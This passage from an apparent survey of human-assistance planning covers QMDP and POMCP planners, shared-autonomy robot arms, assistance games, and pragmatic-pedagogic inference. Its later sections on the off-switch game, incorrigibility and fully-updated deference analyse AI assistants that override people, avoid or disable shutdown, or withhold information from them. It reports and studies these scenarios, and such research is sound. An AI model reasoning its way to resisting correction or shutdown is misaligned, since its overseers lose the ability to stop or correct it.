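The true value of asking is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 − 2 = 6. The true value of waiting is 5, because the best action afterwards is to ask. QMDP scores waiting higher, so it waits on every turn, as it did in the kitchen when the assistant could have asked which dish the person wanted.

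The QMDP scores are the same whether the answers are reliable or random. Once the sidekick has waited or asked, QMDP values its position at

Σ b(g) max_a Q_g(a)

which allows a different action for each goal g. A sidekick that still doesn't know the goal has to choose one action for all of them. If it goes through a door at that point, it can expect only

max_a Σ b(g) Q_g(a)

In the example, these are 10 and 0. QMDP assigns the full difference of 10 to any action that postpones the choice, so the sidekick has no reason to give up an extra point for a real answer. If waiting were impossible, a sidekick using QMDP would ask, even if the answers were random.

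POMCP distinguishes the two cases because its tree branches on what the sidekick observes. After "asked, heard east", 90 per cent of the simulations have the east robber as the target, so going east averages 8. After "waited, saw nothing new", the simulations are still evenly split, and both doors average 0. Asking therefore helps when the answers are reliable but not when they are random.

### When asking and waiting paid

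Macindoe first compared QMDP with three other planners that start from the same solution of the fully visible game. One acts on the most likely target. Another looks one step ahead in belief space before using the averaged values. The third asks or otherwise gathers information whenever its belief leaves too much doubt about the best action. Each played 1,000 games on every map with a simulated player who stuck to one robber, took the shortest path to it and made a random move 10 per cent of the time.

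On a map without doors, the four planners took a similar number of steps, because a sidekick that had misjudged the target could easily turn back. The planners also had similar results in Collaborative Ghostbuster, where the sidekick herds ghosts towards the player and can undo most of its moves.

Asking helped most on a symmetrical map where the sidekick had to choose between an east door and a west door. The planner that asked when in doubt asked on its first turn and then followed the best path almost every time. QMDP waited while the player walked up the central corridor, which led to a long chase. On another map, QMDP did better by waiting until the player headed towards one of the rooms, because the delay happened to suit the way this player moved.

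The planner that looked one step ahead sometimes kept asking questions forever. On one map, it stopped at a one-way door because going through would be disastrous if it was wrong about the robber. It calculated that an answer would help, so it asked, but the answer never made it certain enough to go through. It then asked again, because its calculation did not account for facing the same choice on the next turn. The problem resembles Boutilier's ring, where the program has to plan for several questions together, although a short-sighted planner in the ring asks too few.

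POMCP did best overall in Cops and Robbers, over 100 games per map with 50,000 simulations per move. On four of the five maps it asked its question within the first four moves. A version that could not ask was only slightly worse in most cases. The exception was again the map with two doors, where this version tended to gamble on one door early.

These games show that POMCP can make good use of questions, but they are a weak test of how much deeper planning helps. POMCP used the heuristic model, which moved the same way as the simulated player. QMDP used the decision-theoretic model, whose player expects perfect cooperation, and QMDP had no effective way to ask questions. As Macindoe acknowledges, this gave POMCP two advantages. With real players, POMCP would have to plan with a less accurate model.

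### Steering a robot arm

QMDP's weakness matters less when the person gives away information all the time. Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick shows where they want it to go with every movement. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, used QMDP for this task under its other name, hindsight optimisation. They chose it because it is fast enough for continuous movement and because they expected users to find a robot that kept asking questions frustrating. (In one class of games where the human takes the assistant into account, a QMDP-like method is even exact.)

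Their system assigns a probability to each object that the user might want to grasp. It treats a joystick movement as exponentially more likely the more efficiently it leads to the object, much as in the Boltzmann model. The robot then moves in the direction that most reduces the expected remaining cost across all the objects. If a cup and a canteen both lie ahead, the robot can move forward before it is clear which one the user wants. If they lie on opposite sides, there may be no movement that helps with both, and the robot has to rely on the user's input until the probabilities shift.

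Javdani and colleagues update the robot's belief about the user's goal only from the user's inputs, not from the robot's own movements. If the robot moved towards the cup and then counted the arm's progress as a sign that the user wanted the cup, it would become more and more confident in its own guess.

They compared this system with one that predicts a single most likely object and blends in more assistance as its confidence grows. In their version, confidence depended on the distance to the nearest object, so the user got no help at the start of the movement. Ten people with robotics experience used both systems, half of them starting with each. They used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup with each system.

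People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimisation than with blending (p = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (p = 0.021). But they rated their willingness to use it lower, at an average of 4.1 on a seven-point scale, against 4.9 for blending. When asked which they preferred, on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), they averaged 2.9. Neither difference was statistically significant with so few people. Users felt more in control with blending. One said they were a little faster with hindsight optimisation but disliked feeling that it had a mind of its own.

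Some users who preferred blending often gave inputs that opposed the robot's movements. Javdani and colleagues worked out what the robot would have done for one of these users if it had known the right object from the start, and found that the user's inputs would sometimes have opposed those movements too. A more accurate belief about the object would not have solved this user's problem, because the robot was also wrong about how the user wanted to reach it. The robot's list of goals included only objects, not the paths to them.

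The team later extended the work to more people and to tasks where the human and the robot each do part of the job. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) describes a feeding task with 22 people in the analysis and a gift-wrapping task with 28. The journal version, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Collaboration* (2018), reports that people reached their goals faster and with less input than with systems that predict a goal before they assist. People also spent less time idle and collided with the robot less often.

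The 2015 model assumes that users steer as if the robot were not helping. At least one user instead let the robot do most of the steering and touched the joystick only to correct its course. An assistant based on the model would miss that this user left the joystick alone because they were content with where the arm was going. Javdani and colleagues proposed extending the model to a game in which the user and the robot each take the other's behaviour into account.

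## The human as a partner who can teach (2016 to 2026)

The planners described so far treat the person as part of the environment and assume that the person acts the same way whether or not anyone is trying to learn from them. But people often behave differently in front of a learner. A cook with a new helper may start with the one ingredient that no other dish uses, so the helper can tell which dish they are making. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the person as a second player, who can choose an action partly for what the assistant will learn from it.

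### The assistance game

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works out a reward function from someone's behaviour, usually assuming that the person is simply doing the task well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that making a cup of coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee, and that explaining the steps and showing it where the spare supplies are would work better.

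Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is now usually called an assistance game. It consists of:

- a set of world states s, which both players can see
- a set of actions for the human, a_H, and another for the assistant, a_R
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a starting distribution P₀(s, θ) and a discount factor γ

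The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn at random from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees θ, which stays fixed. At each step both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximises the expected discounted sum of that reward.

The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues takes the person's policy as given, whereas solving an assistance game means finding policies for both the person and the assistant. The game's reward function contains no bonus for teaching or learning, so the person teaches only to the extent that a better-informed assistant will increase their shared reward.

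### When a worse action teaches more

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example to prove that doing a task as well as possible can be the wrong choice when a learner is watching. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each, and the game ends.

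Suppose θ is 0.49, so that staples are slightly more valuable. Someone working alone should make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples learns only that θ is probably somewhere in the lower half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 from their own output but gains 4.1 from the robot's.

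Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one paperclip and one staple followed by 50 of each are worth 51 for any θ. Together with the matching calculation for paperclips, this means the person should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5.

In a simulated navigation task, a person steers a robot around a grid for the first half of the episode, and the robot then acts alone from a random position. A person giving an expert demonstration goes to the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. A person who is teaching also visits the other rewarding area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones, even though it used ordinary IRL throughout,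 which does not assume that the person is teaching.

### Turning the game into a POMDP

In a decentralised POMDP, several cooperating agents each have private information. These problems are NEXP-complete in general, and NEXP is believed to be harder than PSPACE. An assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to reduce the game to a single-agent POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator chooses the assistant's action and gives the person a decision rule that lists an action for every possible θ. In the kitchen, a rule might be "reach for flour if you want bread, and for stock if you want soup". The person takes the action listed for their own θ, and the coordinator updates its belief from that action. The hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there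 are |S| × |Θ| states. Any pair of policies in the game has a matching coordinator policy with the same expected reward.

There is therefore an optimal pair of policies that depends on the past only through the current state and the assistant's belief about θ.

However, the coordinator must choose among many options at every step. With |A_H| human actions and |Θ| possible goals, there are |A_H|^|Θ| rules, and each can be paired with any of the assistant's |A_R| actions. Three actions on each side and six possible goals give 2,187 options.

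Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through the rules. A POMDP planner that works backwards from the end of the game evaluates complete plans for the assistant, including its response to each thing the person might do. The person knows θ and can see everything else that matters. Given a plan, the planner can therefore calculate the person's best action for each θ and discard the rest:

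V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max_{a_H} Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) V_σ(a_H)(s′, θ)

Here σ is a plan that begins with the assistant's action a_R, σ(a_H) is the part of the plan that follows if the person does a_H, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The planner now chooses only among the assistant's own actions, three instead of 2,187 in the example above, and still finds an optimal solution. This reduces the time and memory needed for each planning step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|.

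The original reduction also assumed a perfectly rational person. The new update can drop this assumption by replacing the maximum with an average over the person's actions, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities can come from the Boltzmann formula or any other rule based on the actions' values.

Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking game in which each player adds one ingredient or nothing at each step, and both score 1 if they complete the recipe that the person wants. With two ingredients, the times to find an optimal solution were:

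| Possible recipes | Standard update | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the new update was about 3,500 times faster. The same change to POMCP, the tree-search planner, makes it estimate the value of each human action separately for each θ as it searches. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, this raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.63, although results varied widely between runs. The overall problem remains hard, because planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when there are few actions.

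### Fixing the person's policy

The game becomes simpler if the designer decides in advance how the person behaves. Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the assistant's best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, a result that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use as the starting point for their own planner. They call it an assistance POMDP. The human policy π_H(a_H | s, θ) becomes part of the dynamics:

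P(s′, a_H | s, θ, a_R) = π_H(a_H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

The assistant observes s′ and a_H but not θ. Any POMDP method, including the tree search described earlier, can then plan the assistant's actions. The fixed policy can describe a person who teaches, but this simulated person will not change their teaching if the assistant understands more quickly or slowly than expected.

An assistant that solves such a problem asks questions only when the answers are worth having, without needing a rule for when to ask. In the earlier kitchen example, asking which dish the person wants was worth 8 points. If the only alternative is to start the likelier dish, the assistant should ask when it gives that dish a probability below 0.9 and start cooking when the probability is higher. If both dishes begin with clearing the counter, the assistant may have reason to do that before asking, because the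 person might reveal their choice in the meantime by reaching for the flour.

Neural networks can learn such behaviour by training on the shared reward. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) mention networks that developed their own ways of sharing information, seeking it and answering questions. They cite *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, which proposes this kind of interaction as an alternative to training on rewards or demonstrations. In another variant, from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), the assistant learns the whole reward function at some later time and must decide how to act until then. This gives it a reason to avoid steps that would rule out goals the person might turn out to have.

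A shared reward can also produce behaviour that looks unhelpful. Emmons and colleagues let each player see only part of the world, and prove that an assistant with exactly the same reward as the person must sometimes restrict what the person sees. This holds even when both players act optimally and the assistant has another action with the same physical effects that would show the person more. Choosing the less revealing action may be the assistant's only way to communicate information that the person lacks.

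The assistant can also have two further reasons to hide information, both of which depend on how the person behaves. If the person takes whatever option is best at that moment, the assistant may hide some information to learn from the choice what the person prefers. This reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want. If the person makes more mistakes when they have all the information, the assistant may leave some out to make the decision easier.

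### Pedagogic people and pragmatic assistants

In the full game, the person's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the assistant's best interpretation depends on why the person chose it. The assistant would seem to need beliefs about the person's beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on without end.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, took a solution from cognitive scientists' models of teaching. A pedagogic person chooses actions with an eye to what the assistant will conclude from them. A pragmatic assistant expects this, much as a listener assumes that a speaker chose their words for a reason. A literal assistant, by contrast, interprets every action as though the person were working alone. The pedagogic person's behaviour and the pragmatic assistant's belief update are:

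P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) b(θ)

These are the Boltzmann model and Bayes' rule again, except that the value Q now depends on the assistant's belief b. The value of the person's action depends partly on the belief b′ it produces, because the assistant's next move depends on b′. But b′ in turn depends on the probabilities in the first line, so Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, a set of probabilities and interpretations that satisfies both lines at once. They calculate it backwards from the end of the game, assuming that the person can work out what the assistant currently believes.

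In one of their examples, a person wants soup, but the assistant initially believes they want salad. On the second turn, the person does nothing. A literal assistant still believes the person wants salad. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach, and concludes that the person wants soup. Given the same actions from the person, only the pragmatic assistant completes the soup.

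With four possible recipes, the pairs completed the right one this often:

| How reliably the person chooses | Person acts as a lone expert, literal assistant | Pedagogic person, pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1, the person's actions are too erratic to convey much information. By β = 2.5, the pedagogic pair does about as well as a flawless expert paired with a literal assistant.

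Waiting is also a signal in a game that Malik and colleagues solved, but it has a different meaning there. The person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If they want soup, they prepare tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. If they want a sandwich, they do nothing, because adding any ingredient is more likely to confuse the assistant. To learn anything from a pause, the assistant has to understand what the person would have done if they had wanted soup.

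### Agreeing on what a signal means

A game can have several fixed points. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button could just as well mean the red object, as long as both players used the same code. If they use different codes, they will fail every time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their optimal pair assumes perfect coordination before the game starts, which they call clearly infeasible in reality.

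People often settle such questions by choosing what economists call a focal point, an option that stands out, such as matching colours. Partners who interact repeatedly could also learn a convention from experience. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games.

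Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study of whether people teach as the theory predicts. Twelve people each cooked with two virtual robots, a pragmatic one and a literal one, and had two steps to complete each recipe. The robots had similar success rates with two, three or four possible recipes, but the pragmatic robot did significantly better with five. Ten of the 12 people preferred the pragmatic robot.

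The researchers told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer", which may have influenced these ratings. The labels seem to have had less effect on how people cooked. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one said she always chose ingredients that would rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This is some evidence that teaching comes naturally, but the group was very small and ten of its members had a technical background.

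### Four levels of reasoning

Even with the cheaper update, calculating a fixed point is too slow for an assistant that has to respond immediately. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a much shorter calculation gives the optimal solution. In their version the person acts first at each step, and the assistant sees the action before it responds. They replace the endless chain of beliefs about beliefs with four levels:

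- H0 is a person who does the task as if alone, with Boltzmann noise.
- R1 is a literal assistant, which assumes that the person is H0, updates its belief accordingly, and responds with some noise of its own.
- H2 is a pedagogic person, who predicts how R1 would interpret and respond to each action and chooses with that in mind.
- R3 is a pragmatic assistant, which assumes that the person is H2 and takes the action with the best expected result.

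Only R3 acts in the real world. It works through the other three levels in its own calculations. When it evaluates an action, it assumes that everyone will know the goal from the next step on. QMDP makes the same assumption, which is usually false but holds in this class of games.

### The limit on literal inference

Lazarski and Fisac illustrate the problem with a block-building task. A person and an assistant have stacked one block on another and will add one more block each. The person wants either a low shape or a tall one. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 point and each incorrect block loses 1.

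Let b be the assistant's prior belief in the low shape, and suppose that the person places a block at the side. A perfectly rational H0 who wants the low shape does this with probability 1. If they want the tall shape, they can start with either block, so they do it with probability ½. R1's belief in the low shape is therefore

b′ = b × 1 / (b × 1 + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the most that R1 can learn from the action. With a prior of 0.25, its belief rises to at most 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, and it rises less if R1 assumes that the person is not perfectly rational.

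R1 then has to place the last block. Placing it at the side gives the pair an expected reward of 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and placing it on top gives 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so R1 places it on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had put their own block on top instead, R1 would have been certain that they wanted the tall shape and would have added the side block. Someone who wants the low shape therefore cannot get it, whatever they do. This happens whenever the prior is below ⅓, where 2b / (1 + b) equals ½.

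A similar limit exists with any number of goals. Suppose an action is one of k equally good choices for the true goal and one of m for a rival goal. If H0 is perfectly rational, seeing this action multiplies the odds of the true goal over the rival by m/k, which is 2 in the block task. In a longer task, several such actions could still persuade a literal assistant. At a prior of 0.25, a second action with the same likelihoods would raise its belief from 0.4 to 0.57, but in the block task the shape is finished before a second action is possible.

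### How teaching breaks the tie

H0 has no reason to prefer one block order over the other when building the tall shape. H2 does have a reason, because the order affects how R1 will respond. At a prior of 0.25, and with R1's own rationality parameter set to 1, R1 responds to a side block with another side block about 40 per cent of the time, and to a top block with another top block about 12 per cent of the time. The expected rewards for H2 are:

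| H2 wants | Places a block at the side | Places a block on top |
|---|---|---|
| The low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now does better to start with the top block, because this removes all of R1's uncertainty and makes a mistake less likely. A perfectly rational H2 therefore never starts the tall shape with a side block. When R3 sees a side block, its belief in the low shape goes to 1 from any prior above zero.

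The tie breaks only because H2 expects R1 to make mistakes. If R1 always took its best action, it would complete the tall shape after either block, and H2 would be indifferent again. As R1 becomes more reliable, the advantage of starting the tall shape with the top block shrinks, from 0.56 points when R1's rationality parameter is 1 to 0.04 when it is 10. When the prior is below ⅓, the person's own rationality parameter has to grow exponentially with R1's to keep the signal clear. Lazarski and Fisac treat R1's noise as a setting that the designer chooses.

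The noise in a real person's choices also matters. With the same prior and R1's parameter still at 1, a side block from an H2 with β = 5 raises R3's belief in the low shape to about 0.86. With β = 1, that belief rises only to about 0.40, and R3 builds the tall shape, as R1 would.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fisac prove that R3 and H2, both perfectly rational, are an optimal pair for the whole remaining game if it meets two conditions:

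1. For every goal, none of H2's best actions is also a best action for a different goal.
2. Signalling costs nothing. After any of these actions, the pair can still earn as much as if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

Such games are called action-separable. The first condition lets R3 learn the goal from a single action, and the second then lets the pair earn as much as any fully informed team could. No other pair of policies can do better, so further levels such as H4 and R5 would add nothing.

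Their algorithm checks both conditions and, if they hold, returns the actions that signal each goal. The number of calculations is proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions on each side. In the block task, both conditions hold for every prior strictly between 0 and 1, so the person can always get the shape they want. Lazarski and Fisac call such an assistant corrigible, meaning the person can correct a wrong belief before the assistant acts on it.

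Their experiment consists of calculations for this one task, with no human participants. They plotted the assistant's belief after a side block for a range of priors and levels of human rationality. As the person became more rational, R1's belief levelled off at 2b / (1 + b), where b is the prior, while R3's passed ½ and approached certainty, even from a prior of 0.01.

The class of games is narrow because each goal must have at least one signalling action of its own, so there cannot be more goals than distinct human actions. The block task has two of each. The house-building game that Laidlaw and colleagues use has over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and just over 20,000 actions. The paperclip game fails both conditions, since it has three human actions for infinitely many values of θ, and a person with θ = 0.49 has to give up some reward to send the right signal.

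Even the block task is not action-separable at the start. The first block is the same for both shapes, so it can't signal which one is the goal, and the theorem applies only once two blocks are in place. If one action is best for several goals, the algorithm reports that the conditions fail and stops. Lazarski and Fisac leave such cases, where each action only narrows down the possible goals, to future work.

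They also argue that a pragmatic assistant gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is inaccurate. However, the earlier *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a pragmatic assistant with a person who is not teaching always does worse than a literal assistant with a person who is teaching. In the block task with a prior of 0.25, R1 would complete the right shape 75 per cent of the time by always building the tall one. R3 would do so 62.5 per cent of the time with a perfectly rational H0, because H0 may start the tall shape from the side.

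## What happens when the model of the human is wrong (2017 to 2026)

In the block-building task, the pragmatic assistant lost reward when the person was not teaching, because it assumed they were. All the assistants described so far make assumptions about how people act and what goals they might have. If an assumption is wrong, the person may need to step in and stop the assistant, and an early debate was about whether the assistant would let them.

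### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an assistant three options. The assistant can carry out an action at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person decide whether to switch the assistant off. Only the person knows what the action is worth to them.

Suppose the assistant believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who judges perfectly allows the action only when it is good, so deferring to that person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person errs 20 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. Deferring remains the best option as long as the person errs less than about 43 per cent of the time.

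The answer also depends on how sure the assistant is. With the same person, who errs 20 per cent of the time, the assistant calculates:

| Belief that the action is good | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 5.6 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |

The assistant defers when its belief that the action is good is between ⅓ and 8/9. Above that, it expects the person to block a good action more often than a bad one, so it overrides them. This can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But if the assistant is certain the action is good when its belief should be 0.6, it gets −2 on average by acting, compared with 3.2 by deferring.

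Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives. For a person who makes mistakes, they take the assistant's belief about the action's value to be a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better alternative is then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how quickly this probability rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the assistant's best guess. Deferring therefore helps when the assistant is unsure and the person's decisions follow the action's value closely. If the person pressed the switch at random, π′ would be zero and deferring could never be the best option.

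Designers can't solve the problem by making the assistant as uncertain as possible, because an assistant that ignores good evidence about what people want is less useful to them. In simulations, this loss of usefulness grew faster when the assistant had more actions to choose from. The calculation also assumes that the assistant's belief is sound. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by adding a move in which Nature draws the action's value from a known probability distribution.

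### An error the assistant can't see

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a bug in an assistant's reward function can make it disregard what a person tells it. In Carey's game, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the assistant calculate 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at either 2 or 54, so it prefers that action to the safe one whatever the person says about θ.

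θ is 1 for half of the faulty assistants, so the loss of 50 occurs in 5 per cent of games. This takes 2.5 points off the average, and since no game can earn more than 2 points, the person loses on average whatever they do. Giving the assistant a shutdown option makes no difference, because a faulty assistant treats the command to shut down as evidence about θ and rates continuing as better under both values.

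Carey then makes the assistant obey the shutdown command automatically. The person can now order the safe action and press the switch if the assistant does something else. This strategy earns 0.9 points on average. But if a faulty assistant can avoid the switch, it does. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound assistants shut down as well. If the reward instead equals what the assistant expects to earn by continuing, the assistant may still avoid the switch if doing so gains it even a trivial amount.

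The theorem assumes a correct belief about θ, so these games don't contradict it. But the games do show that an assistant may ignore the off switch in exactly the cases where people would want one. Carey argues for a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even when the rest of the system is faulty. The assistant would also need some reason not to remove the module, and Carey leaves open how to provide one.

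### Fully updated deference

Another objection concerns a bug-free assistant that has finished learning. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and includes an exchange between him and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper.

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the assistant's only source of information. A real assistant could disable the switch, keep watching the person, and act once it had learned what it needed. With the numbers above, deferring to a person who errs 20 per cent of the time is worth 3.2, while learning the action's true value first is worth 6, minus any loss from the delay. The assistant therefore has a reason to resist being switched off even while it is uncertain, because it expects to know better later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues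 had raised this possibility as a limitation of their model.

If the assistant's prior belief includes the person's true preferences, it may end up doing what they want anyway. If the prior excludes them, the assistant settles on the best of the wrong candidates and sees no further reason to defer. In the article's example, an AI knows that people care about colour but is otherwise convinced that they want the universe filled with paperclips. When they try to switch it off, it finds out their favourite colour and keeps pursuing the paperclip goal.

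The same thing can happen in the off-switch game. Suppose the action is really worth −20, but the assistant considers only +10 and +5 possible. Under either value, a person who errs 20 per cent of the time would press the switch with probability 0.2. The two likelihoods are equal, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief unchanged however often the person presses.

Russell replied that this requires a prior that gives the truth zero probability, which a designer should avoid. An assistant that starts with a broad prior would learn gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. He added that a near miss might not matter much. If the assistant's best candidate gave people 99.9 per cent of the possible utility, they would probably still be far better off than without its help.

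Yudkowsky answered that an assistant stops looking for evidence when more isn't worth the effort, which can happen well before the assistant is certain. It can also predict this point and protect itself in advance. In Yudkowsky's view, any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values.

So the disagreement is mainly about how good a prior people can write. Yudkowsky's argument holds on the narrower point about the switch. An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it is no longer uncertain, and people will most need to stop it then if its prior was wrong.

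### Checking the model against behaviour

An assistant can sometimes tell that its model of the person is wrong. For example, if the action were good, a person who errs 20 per cent of the time would press the switch ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts. Bayes' rule compares the assistant's hypotheses only with each other, so the assistant will miss this sign unless it also checks how well its best hypothesis fits the person's behaviour.

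*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proposes a check of this kind. In its simulations, a person orders one of ten actions in each round, and the assistant decides whether to obey. An action's value is the sum of its features, weighted by θ. An assistant with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys, because it learns the weights and corrects the person's mistakes.

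An assistant that lacks some relevant features obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. An assistant with extra, irrelevant features obeys more than it needs to but still learns the right weights eventually. If designers are unsure what matters to people, they should therefore include too many features instead of too few.

The assistant obeys the first ten orders and uses them for the check. For each one, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and tests whether it would have chosen the same action with those weights. If it has all the relevant features, the answer should nearly always be yes. Suppose it knows only the prices of three brands of flour, and the person orders the middle one. Someone who cared only about price would want the cheapest or perhaps the most expensive, so the order suggests that something else matters, such as an allergy.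 If many orders fail the test, the assistant stops inferring what the person wants and simply obeys. In the simulations, this assistant did better than one without the check when features were missing, and equally well when they were not.

Carey points out that the check relies on the rest of the assistant's model. Suppose the assistant represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then carries out the bad action every time.

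### People who teach less than expected

The earlier result that a literal assistant copes better with a wrong assumption about whether the person is teaching comes from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, which proves it in two steps. First, a person working with a literal assistant does at least as well by teaching as by not teaching, because teaching is by definition an improvement with that assistant. Second, when the person doesn't teach, a literal assistant does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is the best response to such a person.

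Milli and Dragan also tested both assistants on recordings of 60 people moving through small grids. Each of three tile colours could be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people were asked only to earn points. In the other, the teaching condition, they knew that a learner would see their route and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. The literal assistant identified the reward function more accurately in both conditions, although the difference was not statistically significant in the teaching condition.

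One reason is that some people who had been asked to teach didn't do so in the way the model expected. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of them better than the literal model did. Simulating this mixture reduced the pragmatic assistant's accuracy to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal one. But a pragmatic assistant with 90 per cent accuracy would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. (Lazarski and Fisac's argument that pragmatic assistants stay more responsive concerns a different task.)

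A model that predicted people's actions better did not improve the pragmatic assistant's inferences either. An example based on Milli and Dragan's proof shows how this can happen. Suppose nine cooks each pick up one ingredient. Three are making bread, and two of them take flour while the other takes salt. Six are making soup, and four of them take stock while the other two take salt. Model A predicts all these frequencies correctly. Model B is right about bread but wrongly predicts that soup cooks take salt two-thirds of the time. Both models assume that bread and soup are equally common.

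When a cook takes salt, model A gives soup a probability of ½, while model B gives it ⅔, which matches the actual share. Model B infers goals from actions better than model A, even though it predicts actions less well, because its error about soup cooks happens to cancel the error in the prior. An assistant's designers therefore can't judge a human model only by how well it predicts behaviour.

### Partners trained without people

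*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared AI partners trained with a model of human play to partners trained with copies of themselves or other AI agents. It used a simplified version of the cooperative video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it. Both cooks know the goal, so the comparison tests the human model on its own.

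Training an AI against itself has worked well in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help the AI. In a cooperative game, a partner's unexpected mistake can hurt both players. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent chooses a branch that will earn them 8 if its partner makes the right move next, which it expects the partner to do. The partner makes a mistake, and they get 1, the worst result in the game.

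The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each of five kitchen layouts. They trained one neural network to imitate half of the players and used it as the AI's practice partner. They trained a second network to imitate the other half and used it in place of a human during testing.

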